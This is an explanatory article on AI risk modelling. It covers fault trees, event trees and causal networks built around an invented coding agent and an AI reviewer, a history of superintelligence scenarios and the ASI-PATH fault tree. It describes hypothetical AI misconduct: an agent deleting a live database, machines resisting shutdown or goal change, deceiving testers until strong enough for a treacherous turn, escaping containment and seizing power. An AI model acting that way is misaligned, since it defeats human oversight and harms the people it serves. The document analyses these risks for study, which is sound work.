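# How published models of AI risk have changed, from early scenarios to formal causal models

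## What a risk model is, and the forms it takes

A risk model is an explicit account of how a source of danger could lead to harm, with or without numbers. Nuclear and aviation engineers, banks and insurers have relied on such models for decades. The practice is younger in artificial intelligence. Since the 1960s, people have described how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, at first in short scenarios and later in fault trees, chains of premises with probabilities, causal diagrams and Bayesian networks. Researchers still publish stories about AI as well, some of them based on forecasts.

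Risk analysts call a source of danger, such as a dangerous capability of an AI system, a hazard. A pathway is a sequence of causes and effects that leads from a hazard to a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides modelling into scenario building, which lays out the pathways, and risk estimation, which assigns them a likelihood and a severity. This fits a 1981 definition by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who described risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

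*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that building a model is useful even before anyone quantifies it, because the work exposes hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence. Touzet and colleagues may therefore be too strict in holding that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions about trade-offs.

### Structure and parameters

One invented example can illustrate all the forms. A company lets a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, work on its servers. A second AI system, the reviewer, checks each command before it runs. For simplicity, the agent issues one destructive command in 2% of months and none in the others. The reviewer misses 10% of destructive commands. Harm occurs when a destructive command gets through, so the probability of harm is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2% a month.

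The structure of this model is its parts and the links between them: an agent, a reviewer, and a harm that occurs only if both fail. The parameters are the 2% and the 10%. Jackson and colleagues note that modellers decide which variables to include and how to combine them before they estimate anything, and warn that these structural choices are hard to revisit later. If the true miss rate is 20% rather than 10%, the answer doubles, but anyone who reruns the tests can correct it. Better measurements of the same two numbers will not fix a model that lacks a link that exists in the world.

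### Stories, lists and trees

A scenario is a description in words of one course of events that ends in harm. For example, a developer asks the agent to free some space on a test server. The agent mistakes the live customer database for an old copy and issues a command to delete it, the reviewer approves the command as routine housekeeping, and the company loses a week of orders. Touzet and colleagues say a scenario should name the hazard and the conditions that must hold beforehand, put the intermediate events in causal order, mark the barriers that could stop them, and end with a definite harm. This example does most of this, and it explains why each step happens. But it covers only one of many possible courses of events, and a reader cannot tell from it whether to expect such a loss in one month out of 500 or one out of 50,000.

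A taxonomy sorts risks into categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Jackson and colleagues cite to show the breadth of the field, catalogues potential and observed risks from AI, and many of its entries overlap. The deleted database might appear there under both unsafe agents and failed oversight. Such a list helps people notice kinds of danger that no vivid story has brought to their attention. But it doesn't link causes to effects, so nobody can calculate a risk from it.

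A fault tree works backwards from a harmful event, called the top event, to its causes, which are joined by gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below it happens, while an OR gate requires only one of them. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each event does not happen and subtracts the result from one. The agent's command and the reviewer's miss sit under an AND gate, which gives the 0.2%. If a human engineer also deletes the database by mistake in 0.1% of months, with no reviewer to stop it, an OR gate joins this second route to the first. The top event then has probability 1 − (0.998 × 0.999), or about 0.3%.

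The tree also yields minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. The two here are the agent's command together with the reviewer's miss, and the engineer's slip alone. The slip is half as likely as the other route, but it requires only one failure, which is a good reason to look at it early. Combinations deserve attention too. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that, in NASA's experience, several frequent and nearly harmless events occurring together often do more damage to safety than one rare and dramatic failure.

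Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forwards from a first event, branching on whether each safeguard succeeds or fails. In this example, leaving out the engineer, the first event is the destructive command, which occurs in 2% of months. The first branch is whether the reviewer catches it. If the reviewer misses it, the second is whether a backup restores the data, which we assume happens four times in five. The reviewer then stops a destructive command in 1.8% of months, the company suffers an outage and recovers in 0.16%, and it loses the data for good in 0.04%. The event tree therefore separates outcomes of different severity, which the fault tree could not do with its single top event. Analysts often combine the two, using an event tree to set out the order of events and a fault tree for each safeguard to estimate the probability that it fails.

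The first large-scale trial of this combination was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the US Atomic Energy Commission began and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), completed. About fifty commercial reactors were running in the United States and none had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity, so Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his team had to estimate the risk instead of measuring it. The team broke accidents into events, gave each a probability and combined them, a practice now known as probabilistic risk assessment. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, officials had long thought of a major accident as a one-in-a-million event. The 1974 draft put the overall accident probability at one in 17,000, mainly from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several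 safeguards at once. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the NRC's website, recounts that an outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". In 1979 the commission disowned the executive summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later and involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant.

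### When one failure makes another more likely

Multiplying 2% by 10% assumes that the two failures are independent: a destructive command from the agent is no harder for the reviewer to spot than any other. Suppose instead that the two systems learned from similar data and share a blind spot. Both misread servers with an unfamiliar layout. The 10% came from tests on ordinary commands, but of the destructive commands that the agent really issues, the reviewer misses 60%. The general rule for two events is

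P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and it gives 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or 1.2% a month. The risk is six times the first estimate, although the agent errs no more often than before and the reviewer would still score 10% on the old test. Reactor engineers knew the problem. An appendix to the Rasmussen study, *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), describes common mode failures in simple terms as multiple failures with a single cause.

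Jackson and colleagues find that most current models of AI risk assume their parameters are independent, rarely with good reason, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. They attribute this assumption to the practical difficulty of estimating correlations. Five parameters make ten pairs that might be correlated, ten parameters make forty-five, and each correlation requires another uncertain estimate. Statistical tools such as copulas describe how variables move together without making any claim about causes, so they would give the correct risk for the coding agent without explaining it.

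A Bayesian network can represent the reason as a variable. It is a graph of variables connected by arrows, with no loops, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. For the coding agent, the new variable is the kind of system it works on in a given month. Arrows run from this variable to the agent's command and to the reviewer's miss, and from both of these to the harm. The following numbers reproduce the totals above.

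| | Familiar systems | Unfamiliar systems | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Agent issues a destructive command | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Reviewer misses it | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Harm with the reviewer on | 0.1% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Harm with the reviewer off | 1% | 5% | 2% |

The network also supports reasoning from effects to causes. Before an accident, the chance that the agent is working on an unfamiliar system is 25%. If an accident happens with the reviewer on, that chance rises to 94%, because months spent on unfamiliar systems account for 1.125 of the 1.2 percentage points of accident risk. Modellers can also enter new evidence, such as a fresh test of the reviewer, at the variable it concerns and update the probabilities of the other variables.

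These models have drawbacks. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. Feedback is also awkward to represent. If engineers retrain the reviewer after every accident, the reviewer and harm affect each other, and a graph without loops can represent this only if the modeller draws each month separately. Touzet and colleagues add that the graph itself is a strong assumption that is difficult to validate in full.

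An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and, often, for the value of outcomes. Suppose the decision is whether to run the reviewer, an accident costs $500,000, and the reviewer's delays cost $6,000 a month. If the failures are independent, the reviewer cuts the monthly risk from 2% to 0.2% and saves $9,000 a month on average, more than the delays cost. With the shared blind spot, it cuts the risk only to 1.2% and saves $4,000, less than the delays cost, so one missing link in the model's structure is enough to reverse the decision.

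### Observing and intervening

The influence diagram rests on the assumption that its numbers describe what would happen if the company switched the reviewer off. Accident records may not contain those numbers. Suppose that teams find the reviewer slow, so they switch it off in every month of work on familiar systems, where the risk is low, and leave it on otherwise. In the records, harm occurs in 1% of months without the reviewer and 4.5% of months with it. A manager who reads only these totals could conclude that the reviewer causes accidents, or at least that the company can do without it.

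If the company switched the reviewer off everywhere, harm would occur in 2% of months, twice the 1% recorded for months without it. If the company kept the reviewer on everywhere, harm would occur in 1.2% of months. The 1% is the rate observed when teams chose to work without the reviewer, while the 2% is the rate expected if the company intervened to switch it off. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who formalised Bayesian networks, writes the first as P(harm | off) and the second as P(harm | do(off)). Jackson and colleagues also credit Pearl with the do-calculus, a mathematical framework for predicting the effects of interventions.

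The arrows in a causal model stand for causes, so the model can be used to predict what would happen if someone intervened. To work out the effect of switching the reviewer off, the modeller deletes the arrow from the kind of system to the teams' choice, sets the reviewer to "off" in every month, and leaves the other arrows alone. Familiar months then contribute 0.75 × 1% and unfamiliar months 0.25 × 5%, for a total of 2%. A Bayesian network whose arrows record only statistical dependence does not justify this step. Two such networks can fit the same records equally well even if an arrow in one is reversed in the other, and they would then give different predictions for the intervention.

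The answer still assumes that the agent issues destructive commands as often without the reviewer as with it. No team has ever worked on an unfamiliar system without the reviewer, so the 5% for that case comes from the model's structure, in which every unchecked destructive command does damage. If the agent behaves differently when unchecked, the figure would be wrong. The company could test the assumption by switching the reviewer off at random on copies of its servers.

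The same model also shows that the teams' policy is backwards. The reviewer lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points on familiar systems, from 1% to 0.1%, but by only 0.5 points on unfamiliar ones, where it shares the agent's blind spot.

### Five questions for any model

Formality is a poor guide to a model's quality, because a careful scenario can be sounder than a formal network built on guesses. We can compare such different models by asking the same five questions about each.

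1. What outcome does the model explain? "The agent causes harm" and "the company loses its data for good" differed by a factor of five in the event tree.
2. What parts and links does it have? A missing link, like the shared blind spot, matters as much as a missing part.
3. Where do its numbers come from? They may come from records, from tests, from expert elicitation (a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts) or from the modeller's own guess. Some models have none.
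4. What evidence could change it? For the coding agent, a test of the reviewer on the agent's own mistakes would do so at once.
5. Which interventions can it compare? The fault tree with independent failures makes the reviewer look like an excellent safeguard. It has no place for a reviewer trained on different data, which might be the better purchase.

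## The superintelligence scenario, from Good to Bostrom

In the best-known scenario of catastrophe from AI, people build a machine that designs machines better than they can. Its abilities grow very fast, it pursues a goal that nobody quite intended, and no one manages to stop it. Several writers developed this scenario over about fifty years, each adding a step that earlier versions had left out.

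### Purpose and speed

The argument begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that checkers programs already learned from the record of their games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, outplayed the people who had programmed them. He was responding to many of his contemporaries, who reasoned that machines would always remain under human control because nothing comes out of a machine that its makers did not put in.

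The danger he described requires two failures together, which a fault tree would join with an AND gate. People give a machine an incomplete account of what they want, and the machine then acts too fast or too irrevocably for them to correct it. The machine has to be faster than a person, but not more intelligent. In his first example, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a more serious example, a machine learns to fight a "push-button war" by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that people should be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we ...".

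The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, predicted an "explosion" once people used machines to design better machines. He made the prediction in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), and thought the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He gave a fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long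 as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

This argument establishes that there is a feedback loop but not how strong it is, since each generation of machines might be harder to design than the last. Good (1962) also remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead.

The loop also did not determine whether the outcome would be good or bad. Good's famous paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He later reversed that conclusion without changing the mechanism. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the paper's opening sentence, because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

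*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) already gave competition a central role. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets them first. He also doubted that anyone could confine a superhuman machine. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, one minute for them would be nearly two years for the machine, ample time to devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. Designers could instead build strict rules into the machine, but Vinge expected safe rules to make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them.

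### Motive and advantage

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a fast and powerful machine could have reason to do harm even if its goal looked harmless. A system pursuing almost any goal does better if it continues to exist, since it achieves nothing once switched off. It also does better with more resources and greater abilities. And it has reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a future version with a different goal would work for something else. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted", so they are a default that designers might overcome.

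Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, warned readers against concluding too early that they understand AI, for instance by imagining a mind with human motives. He also gave Good's loop a threshold, by comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is below one, a first improvement produces

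1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

improvements in all, which is 2 for *k* = 0.5 and 10 for *k* = 0.9. If *k* is one or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something outside the formula, such as a shortage of computer chips, brings *k* down. A small difference in *k* can therefore separate a modest gain from an explosion.

Nobody had measured *k*. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky online in late 2008, expected improvements to come from many contributors and spread through the economy, which would prevent any one system from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky continued to expect a rapid local explosion, but his later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* described the growth rate as an open problem.

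The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom assembled these links in *Superintelligence* (2014) and gave several of them the names still in use. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If he is right, a machine would not acquire humane goals merely by becoming more intelligent. His instrumental convergence thesis, which develops Omohundro's drives, holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means.

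Bostrom's next two ideas completed the scenario's course of events, from the first machine to the final harm. In a treacherous turn, a system cooperates while it is weak, because people could still switch it off, and acts against them once it is strong enough to succeed. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

### The paperclip example, sentence by sentence

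Bostrom illustrated the danger with a machine that makes paperclips. Burden's history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), retells the example in five sentences.

1. A company gives a superintelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible.
2. The machine acquires money, equipment and political power, because it can turn them into more paperclips.
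3. It predicts that people will switch it off once they understand its plans, which would mean fewer paperclips.
4. It therefore prevents them from interfering.
5. It converts the Earth, along with everyone on it, into a paperclip factory.

The first sentence repeats the error in Wiener's bottle factory, because the company wanted only a reasonable number of paperclips. Orthogonality means that a highly intelligent machine could have such a trivial goal, but it doesn't establish how likely that is. The sentence also leaves out how the machine got the goal and any test of the same goal in a weaker machine.

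Changing the goal to exactly one million paperclips, followed by a safe shutdown, might not make the machine safe. Burden explains that the machine could never be certain it had made a million, so it might count them over and over, and convert the planet into a machine for counting paperclips. This argument assumes that the machine will do anything to make an error slightly less likely. Designers could tell it to stop once it was 99% sure, but they would have to foresee the problem first.

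The second sentence relies on Omohundro's drive to acquire resources. However, more resources are useful to the machine only if it can get them without giving up too much. A weak machine that tried to seize a bank would probably fail and lose its job at the factory, so the same goal gives it a reason to behave well. Seizing power becomes the better plan only when the machine can expect to succeed.

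That change of plan is the treacherous turn, and it connects the third and fourth sentences. The machine must model what people would do, conceal its intentions, and judge when concealment is no longer necessary. If it can do all this, people learn very little from its good behaviour in tests. If a well-meaning machine and a deceptive one are both certain to pass a test, then by Bayes' rule a pass doesn't change the odds between them. The test becomes informative only if the deceptive machine sometimes makes mistakes, or if the testers can see its reasoning as well as its behaviour.

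The fifth sentence contains the largest step. To convert the Earth, the machine must overcome armed opposition and rebuild much of the world's industry, and the example doesn't explain how it does either. The term "decisive strategic advantage" names the lead the machine would need but leaves open whether any machine could obtain it.

### Four assumptions behind the story

In the paperclip example, the stated causes of catastrophe are a badly chosen goal and the incentives that follow from it. Four other conditions must also hold for these to end in catastrophe. The example contains no argument for those conditions, but the wider literature has an argument for each.

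| Assumption | Argument in its favour | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The machine outgrows human control quickly | Good on machines that design better machines | People meet milder versions of the problem first |
| One system is far ahead of all others | Bostrom on how fast growth magnifies a small lead | Rival systems and their owners resist |
| The machine's goal stays fixed | Omohundro on the drive to protect a goal | Developers correct the goal in time |
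| No response works | Vinge on bans and confinement | People isolate the machine or switch it off |

How quickly the machine improves affects the other three assumptions. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If a machine needs one week to go from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority, the leader finishes long before the rival begins. If it needs five years, the rival is six months behind for most of that time, and governments have years to intervene. Multiplying probabilities for the four assumptions as if they were independent would therefore repeat the mistake of the company whose coding agent and reviewer shared a blind spot.

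Omohundro explained why a capable machine would protect its goal, but its developers can change the goal before the machine can do much to protect it. Correcting the machine later may be hard even with a shutdown button. Burden describes an analysis by Nate Soares and colleagues in which the machine resists shutdown if it values shutdown too little, and provokes people into pressing the button if it values shutdown too much. Balancing the two values does not solve the problem, because the machine then has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

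This analysis treats the machine as an agent that always maximises expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Burden points out that humans do not obviously behave this way, so human-level intelligence does not require it, but it is unclear whether superintelligence does.

### What a scenario can and cannot establish

A scenario can refute a claim of impossibility by providing one coherent counterexample. The paperclip machine does this for the belief that a machine with a harmless goal must itself be harmless, even though nobody expects to build one. A scenario also names mechanisms that researchers can then study separately. The claim that a system with a goal will resist shutdown, for example, is specific enough to suggest an experiment, unlike a general warning that AI might be dangerous.

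Scenarios are much weaker at showing how likely an outcome is. If each of the four assumptions has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. The same story therefore fits estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of ten. Extra detail can mislead because it makes a story more vivid while adding conditions that must also hold.

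Good and Vinge forecast when the machine would arrive, but neither attached a probability to the steps between the machine and the harm. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

A single scenario cannot rank the routes to superintelligence either. Vinge listed four, including computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the human brain, and thought that machines working closely with people might reach superhuman intelligence more easily than AI alone. A story about one route gives a government with a limited budget little basis for choosing between designing AI with better goals, confining it more securely and slowing competition. Later modellers therefore represented the superintelligence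 scenario as a fault tree.

### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom had founded, first became interested in AI through *Superintelligence*. By 2020, few people had examined the book's argument as closely as he had. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview about his doubts.

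Garfinkel first questioned the speed of AI progress in classic accounts, which he said assume a "brain in a box": AI systems do a few narrow tasks and change the world little until one with human-like abilities appears and soon surpasses everybody. He saw no clear reason to expect such a jump. Systems might instead take over one task after another as they gradually become more general and independent. The first system able to do everything a person can do would already outperform people at most tasks, and it would exist alongside many other capable systems. People would probably have seen smaller failures by then. He did not think this guaranteed safety, since governments have seen climate change coming for decades and still handle it badly.

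Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection. In *Superintelligence*, he imagined years in which smarter systems cause fewer accidents, so that people come to believe intelligence makes AI safe, before a treacherous turn occurs. Gradual progress does not guarantee a warning if systems behave well whenever they are too weak to win. But skill at deception would presumably grow gradually too, and people would have a chance to catch systems that deceive badly. This supports Garfinkel, provided developers treat each case as evidence of a deeper problem. If they only train away the deceptions they notice, others may remain undetected.

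Garfinkel also challenged the inference from "most possible goals are dangerous" to "the goals of future AI will probably be dangerous". He observed that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations has them all shut, yet engineers reliably choose it. To predict whether a technology will be dangerous, one has to ask whether the process that produces it favours benign designs.

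This is a good objection to counting possible goals, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's reasoning about means. Survival and resources help a system pursue an open-ended goal, regardless of how many other goals it might have had. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether developers, in training, select systems for good goals or only for good behaviour while someone is watching.

A related objection concerns the difficulty of stating human values precisely. Programmers cannot write down exactly how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, but machine-learning systems have learned to do both from data. Garfinkel asked why human preferences should be different. Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine might understand exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. This answers the claim that understanding is sufficient, but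 it does not show that training will usually produce the wrong goal, which the classic argument requires.

Garfinkel's broader complaint was about the quality of the evidence. The arguments relied on loose concepts such as "goals" and "general intelligence", and on deliberately silly thought experiments. By his recollection, *Superintelligence* gave only about two paragraphs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, although this was the main technique for building advanced agents. He also criticised sceptics who dismissed the argument in print without studying it, and he still supported work on AI safety. He was troubled that people had committed careers and millions of dollars to a case that few had checked.

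Some researchers responded with new arguments that did not rely on a sudden leap. Garfinkel found some of these more plausible, but noted that in 2020 many of them amounted to a couple of blog posts.

### A new story in 2025

Another of Garfinkel's reasons for scepticism was that nobody seemed able to describe an AI catastrophe as concretely as people can describe a pandemic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares attempted such a description in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the story that forms the middle part of the book, a company called Galvanic runs a new AI, Sable, on an enormous number of chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable conceals its intentions, copies itself beyond the company's control and obtains money and human helpers. It later releases an engineered disease, and the survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour before they die too.

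The story adds many details that the paperclip example left out, especially the steps between escaping and gaining power. Sable's goals emerge from training and differ from those its developers wanted, rather than coming from a foolish instruction, which brings the scenario closer to how companies now build AI. Yudkowsky and Soares do not present the details as a forecast. They compare the situation to a game against a strong chess program, where a spectator can predict the winner but not the moves. However, records of many past games support the prediction in chess, while the case for Sable's victory has to rest on argument.

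Clara Collier, in a 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book relies on a rapid jump in capability without properly defending it. The philosopher William MacAskill also criticised its reliance on sudden, large leaps. Their objection affects the book's argument as well as its plot. Yudkowsky and Soares could replace the disease with another weapon and keep their argument, but if AI improves over several years, developers can learn from the failures of systems that are not yet powerful enough to win. Yudkowsky and Soares would then need to show that those lessons would not be enough.

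## ASI-PATH: the superintelligence scenario as a fault tree

In 2016, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, two risk analysts at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, redrew Bostrom's scenario as a fault tree. They had earlier used the same method to study how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), published in a journal in 2017, calls the result ASI-PATH, for Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model. It defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Nothing like it had ever existed, but they argued that the risk still consisted of events and conditions involving people and the technology they build, so the established methods should apply.

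### The top event and six conditions

The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an ASI. Directly below it, an AND gate joins two conditions: the ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, and it then uses that advantage unsafely.

This division depends on what counts as harm. Barrett and Baum did not define "major global catastrophe", but they stipulated that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not in itself a catastrophe, and admitted that this was contestable. Anyone who rejects the stipulation can discard half the tree, because for them the harm is complete once the ASI has its advantage.

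The third layer splits each condition into three. The ASI gains its advantage only if:

1. a superintelligence can arise through takeoff, in which AIs build successively more intelligent AIs;
2. people create a seed AI, the system that starts this process;
3. containment fails.

It then acts unsafely only if:

4. human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
5. the AI does not make its own goals safe;
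6. nothing deters it.

All six conditions must hold, so preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. The paperclip example leaves out the last two. Some writers had argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative by itself, which Bostrom and Omohundro disputed, and Bostrom thought nobody could deter an ASI with a decisive advantage. Barrett and Baum included both conditions so that readers who agree with Bostrom can set both probabilities close to one, while those who disagree can set them lower without rejecting the rest of the model.

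The first condition differs in kind from the other five because takeoff is either possible or not, and no safety policy can change that. A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), represents this uncertainty with a small event tree that has two branches, "possible" and "impossible". The probabilities on these branches are the analyst's degrees of belief, whereas the 2% in the coding-agent example was a frequency.

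### The lower layers

Further down, the tree lists ways each condition could come about. People might create a seed AI by designing something new, such as a machine with human-level general intelligence or a narrower system that is good only at AI research. They might instead emulate a whole human brain, which would require scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model as a simulation. All three steps are necessary, so they belong under an AND gate.

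Containment covers two kinds of measure. Takeoff limits stop an AI from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment restricts it afterwards. Barrett and Baum were inconsistent about how the two combine. They first wrote that containment fails if either kind fails, but in the next sentence they wrote that an ASI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* escapes restriction. The second version fits their definition of containment better, because an AI that never takes off does not need restricting. If each kind of measure independently fails half the time, containment fails in 75% of cases on the first version and 25% on the second. Anyone who calculates with the tree has to choose between the two versions, though few readers would notice the difference in a story.

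The tree is most detailed on the fourth condition, the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. Researchers were pursuing two main approaches. Some wanted to prove mathematically, before launch, that safety measures such as stable goals were correct. Others wanted to train the AI towards safe goals as it improved, which works only if takeoff is slow enough for people to take part. Barrett and Baum added a third category for any other approach. Each kind of attempt can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is mistaken, engineers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, so this part of the tree has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom nodes. To save space, Barrett and Baum drew the five failures once, as "module X", and the two stages once, as "module Y", and reused both modules.

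The thirty nodes are a useful checklist, but assigning probabilities to them can give misleading results. OR gates join the nodes inside the modules, so an attempt fails if any of its ten nodes occurs. Suppose an analyst with no real evidence gives each node a 5% chance and treats them as independent. The attempt then has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of failing. If the analyst splits "implementation failure" into coding errors and hardware faults and gives each of the resulting eleven nodes 5%, the chance rises to about 43%, even though nothing about AI has changed.

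### Where people could intervene

ASI-PATH is also an influence diagram, with decision nodes for five interventions. Arrows run from each decision to the events whose probability it might change.

The decision to set up review boards, for instance, has a separate arrow to each kind of seed-AI project. Barrett and Baum compared such boards to the US government's reviews of dangerous biological research, which help decide whether a project gets public money. They kept the arrows separate because the boards might work better for some kinds of project than for others. A project to imitate parts of the human brain might be large and easy to find, whereas an AI that emerged from the existing internet would have no single project to review. Another arrow runs to the possibility that developers build an ASI without any containment, since the boards could require containment.

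In the fault tree, encouraging safety research has thirty arrows, one for each way that attempts to give the AI safe goals can fail. Persuading developers to try a proof before launch may be fairly easy, but correcting a mistaken theory during takeoff may be almost impossible because there would be too little time.

The other three interventions concern containment. Enhancing human abilities, perhaps with brain-computer interfaces, could help people keep up with a slow takeoff but not a fast one. Confinement restricts an AI through its own hardware or software, for example by allowing it only to answer questions. Enforcement uses other AIs to restrain the AI.

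An arrow does not show how large an effect is, or even whether it is good. Barrett and Baum warned that people with enhanced abilities might create an unsafe ASI themselves, but the arrows they drew from human enhancement run only to the forms of slow takeoff. They said their selection of arrows was only illustrative, so a missing arrow is not evidence that an intervention has no side effects.

### Uncertain numbers and uncertain gates

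The 2016 paper gave no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum considered many of the parameters highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. Each node is therefore either true or false. They still expected the tree to be useful for showing which early developments to watch and where people could intervene.

In the companion chapter, Barrett and Baum explained how the model's numbers might eventually be estimated. An unprecedented technology has no accident record, so the estimates would rely largely on expert judgment, even though experts' forecasts about AI had often been substantially wrong. Barrett and Baum suggested that AI specialists identify the remaining technical steps and that forecasting specialists estimate how long such steps usually take. They also suggested including intermediate steps in the model, so that a wrong forecast could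 be detected before a catastrophe occurred.

Better estimates would not correct a wrong gate. In an alternative version of the branch on safe goals, Barrett and Baum sorted safety measures into those built into the seed AI before takeoff and those that people apply during it. They did not know whether safety required success at both stages. If it does, failure at either stage is enough for catastrophe, and the gate is an OR. If success at one stage is enough for safety, catastrophe requires both to fail, and the gate is an AND. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and proposed calculating the result for each possibility, perhaps assigning a probability to each.

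Suppose the measures before takeoff have a 0.3 chance of failing and those during it a 0.4 chance, independently. Then

AND: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

OR: 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58

Equal weight on both: (0.5 × 0.12) + (0.5 × 0.58) = 0.35.

The 0.35 is a reasonable summary of the analyst's uncertainty but a poor guide to what to do. If engineers perfected the measures before takeoff, the risk in this branch would fall to zero under the AND gate and only to 0.4 under the OR gate. Research to find out which gate is correct would be worth funding before anyone relies on early measures alone.

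The average also doesn't show whether the stages are dependent. Suppose both sets of measures rely on the same mistaken theory, so that the later ones fail 80% of the time when the early ones fail. If the later measures still fail 40% of the time overall, the AND gate gives 0.24 and the OR gate 0.46, much closer together than before. The average is still 0.35, because the AND and OR probabilities for any two events add up to the sum of their separate probabilities, here 0.7, and equal weights always give half of that.

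A second gate, below the first, is also uncertain. It covers the measures built in before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI improves, openness to later training, and a catch-all for other measures. Any one of them may be enough, or the AI may need all four, since a safe goal is of little use if it changes during takeoff. If each of the four independently has a 0.3 chance of failing, and the measures during takeoff still have a 0.4 chance of failing, there are four possible results, one for each combination of gate types.

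| Gate joining the four early measures | Gate joining the two stages | Chance that attempts at safe goals fail |
|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 0.003 |
| OR | AND | 0.30 |
| AND | OR | 0.40 |
| OR | OR | 0.86 |

The highest figure is more than 250 times the lowest, even though the parameters are the same. An analyst who picked one pair of gates and then varied the 0.3 and 0.4 by a few points would miss most of the uncertainty.

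### Putting numbers on a disagreement

Barrett and Baum soon put numbers into the tree, working with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) examined a published dispute between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and matched three points of the dispute to three of the tree's six conditions.

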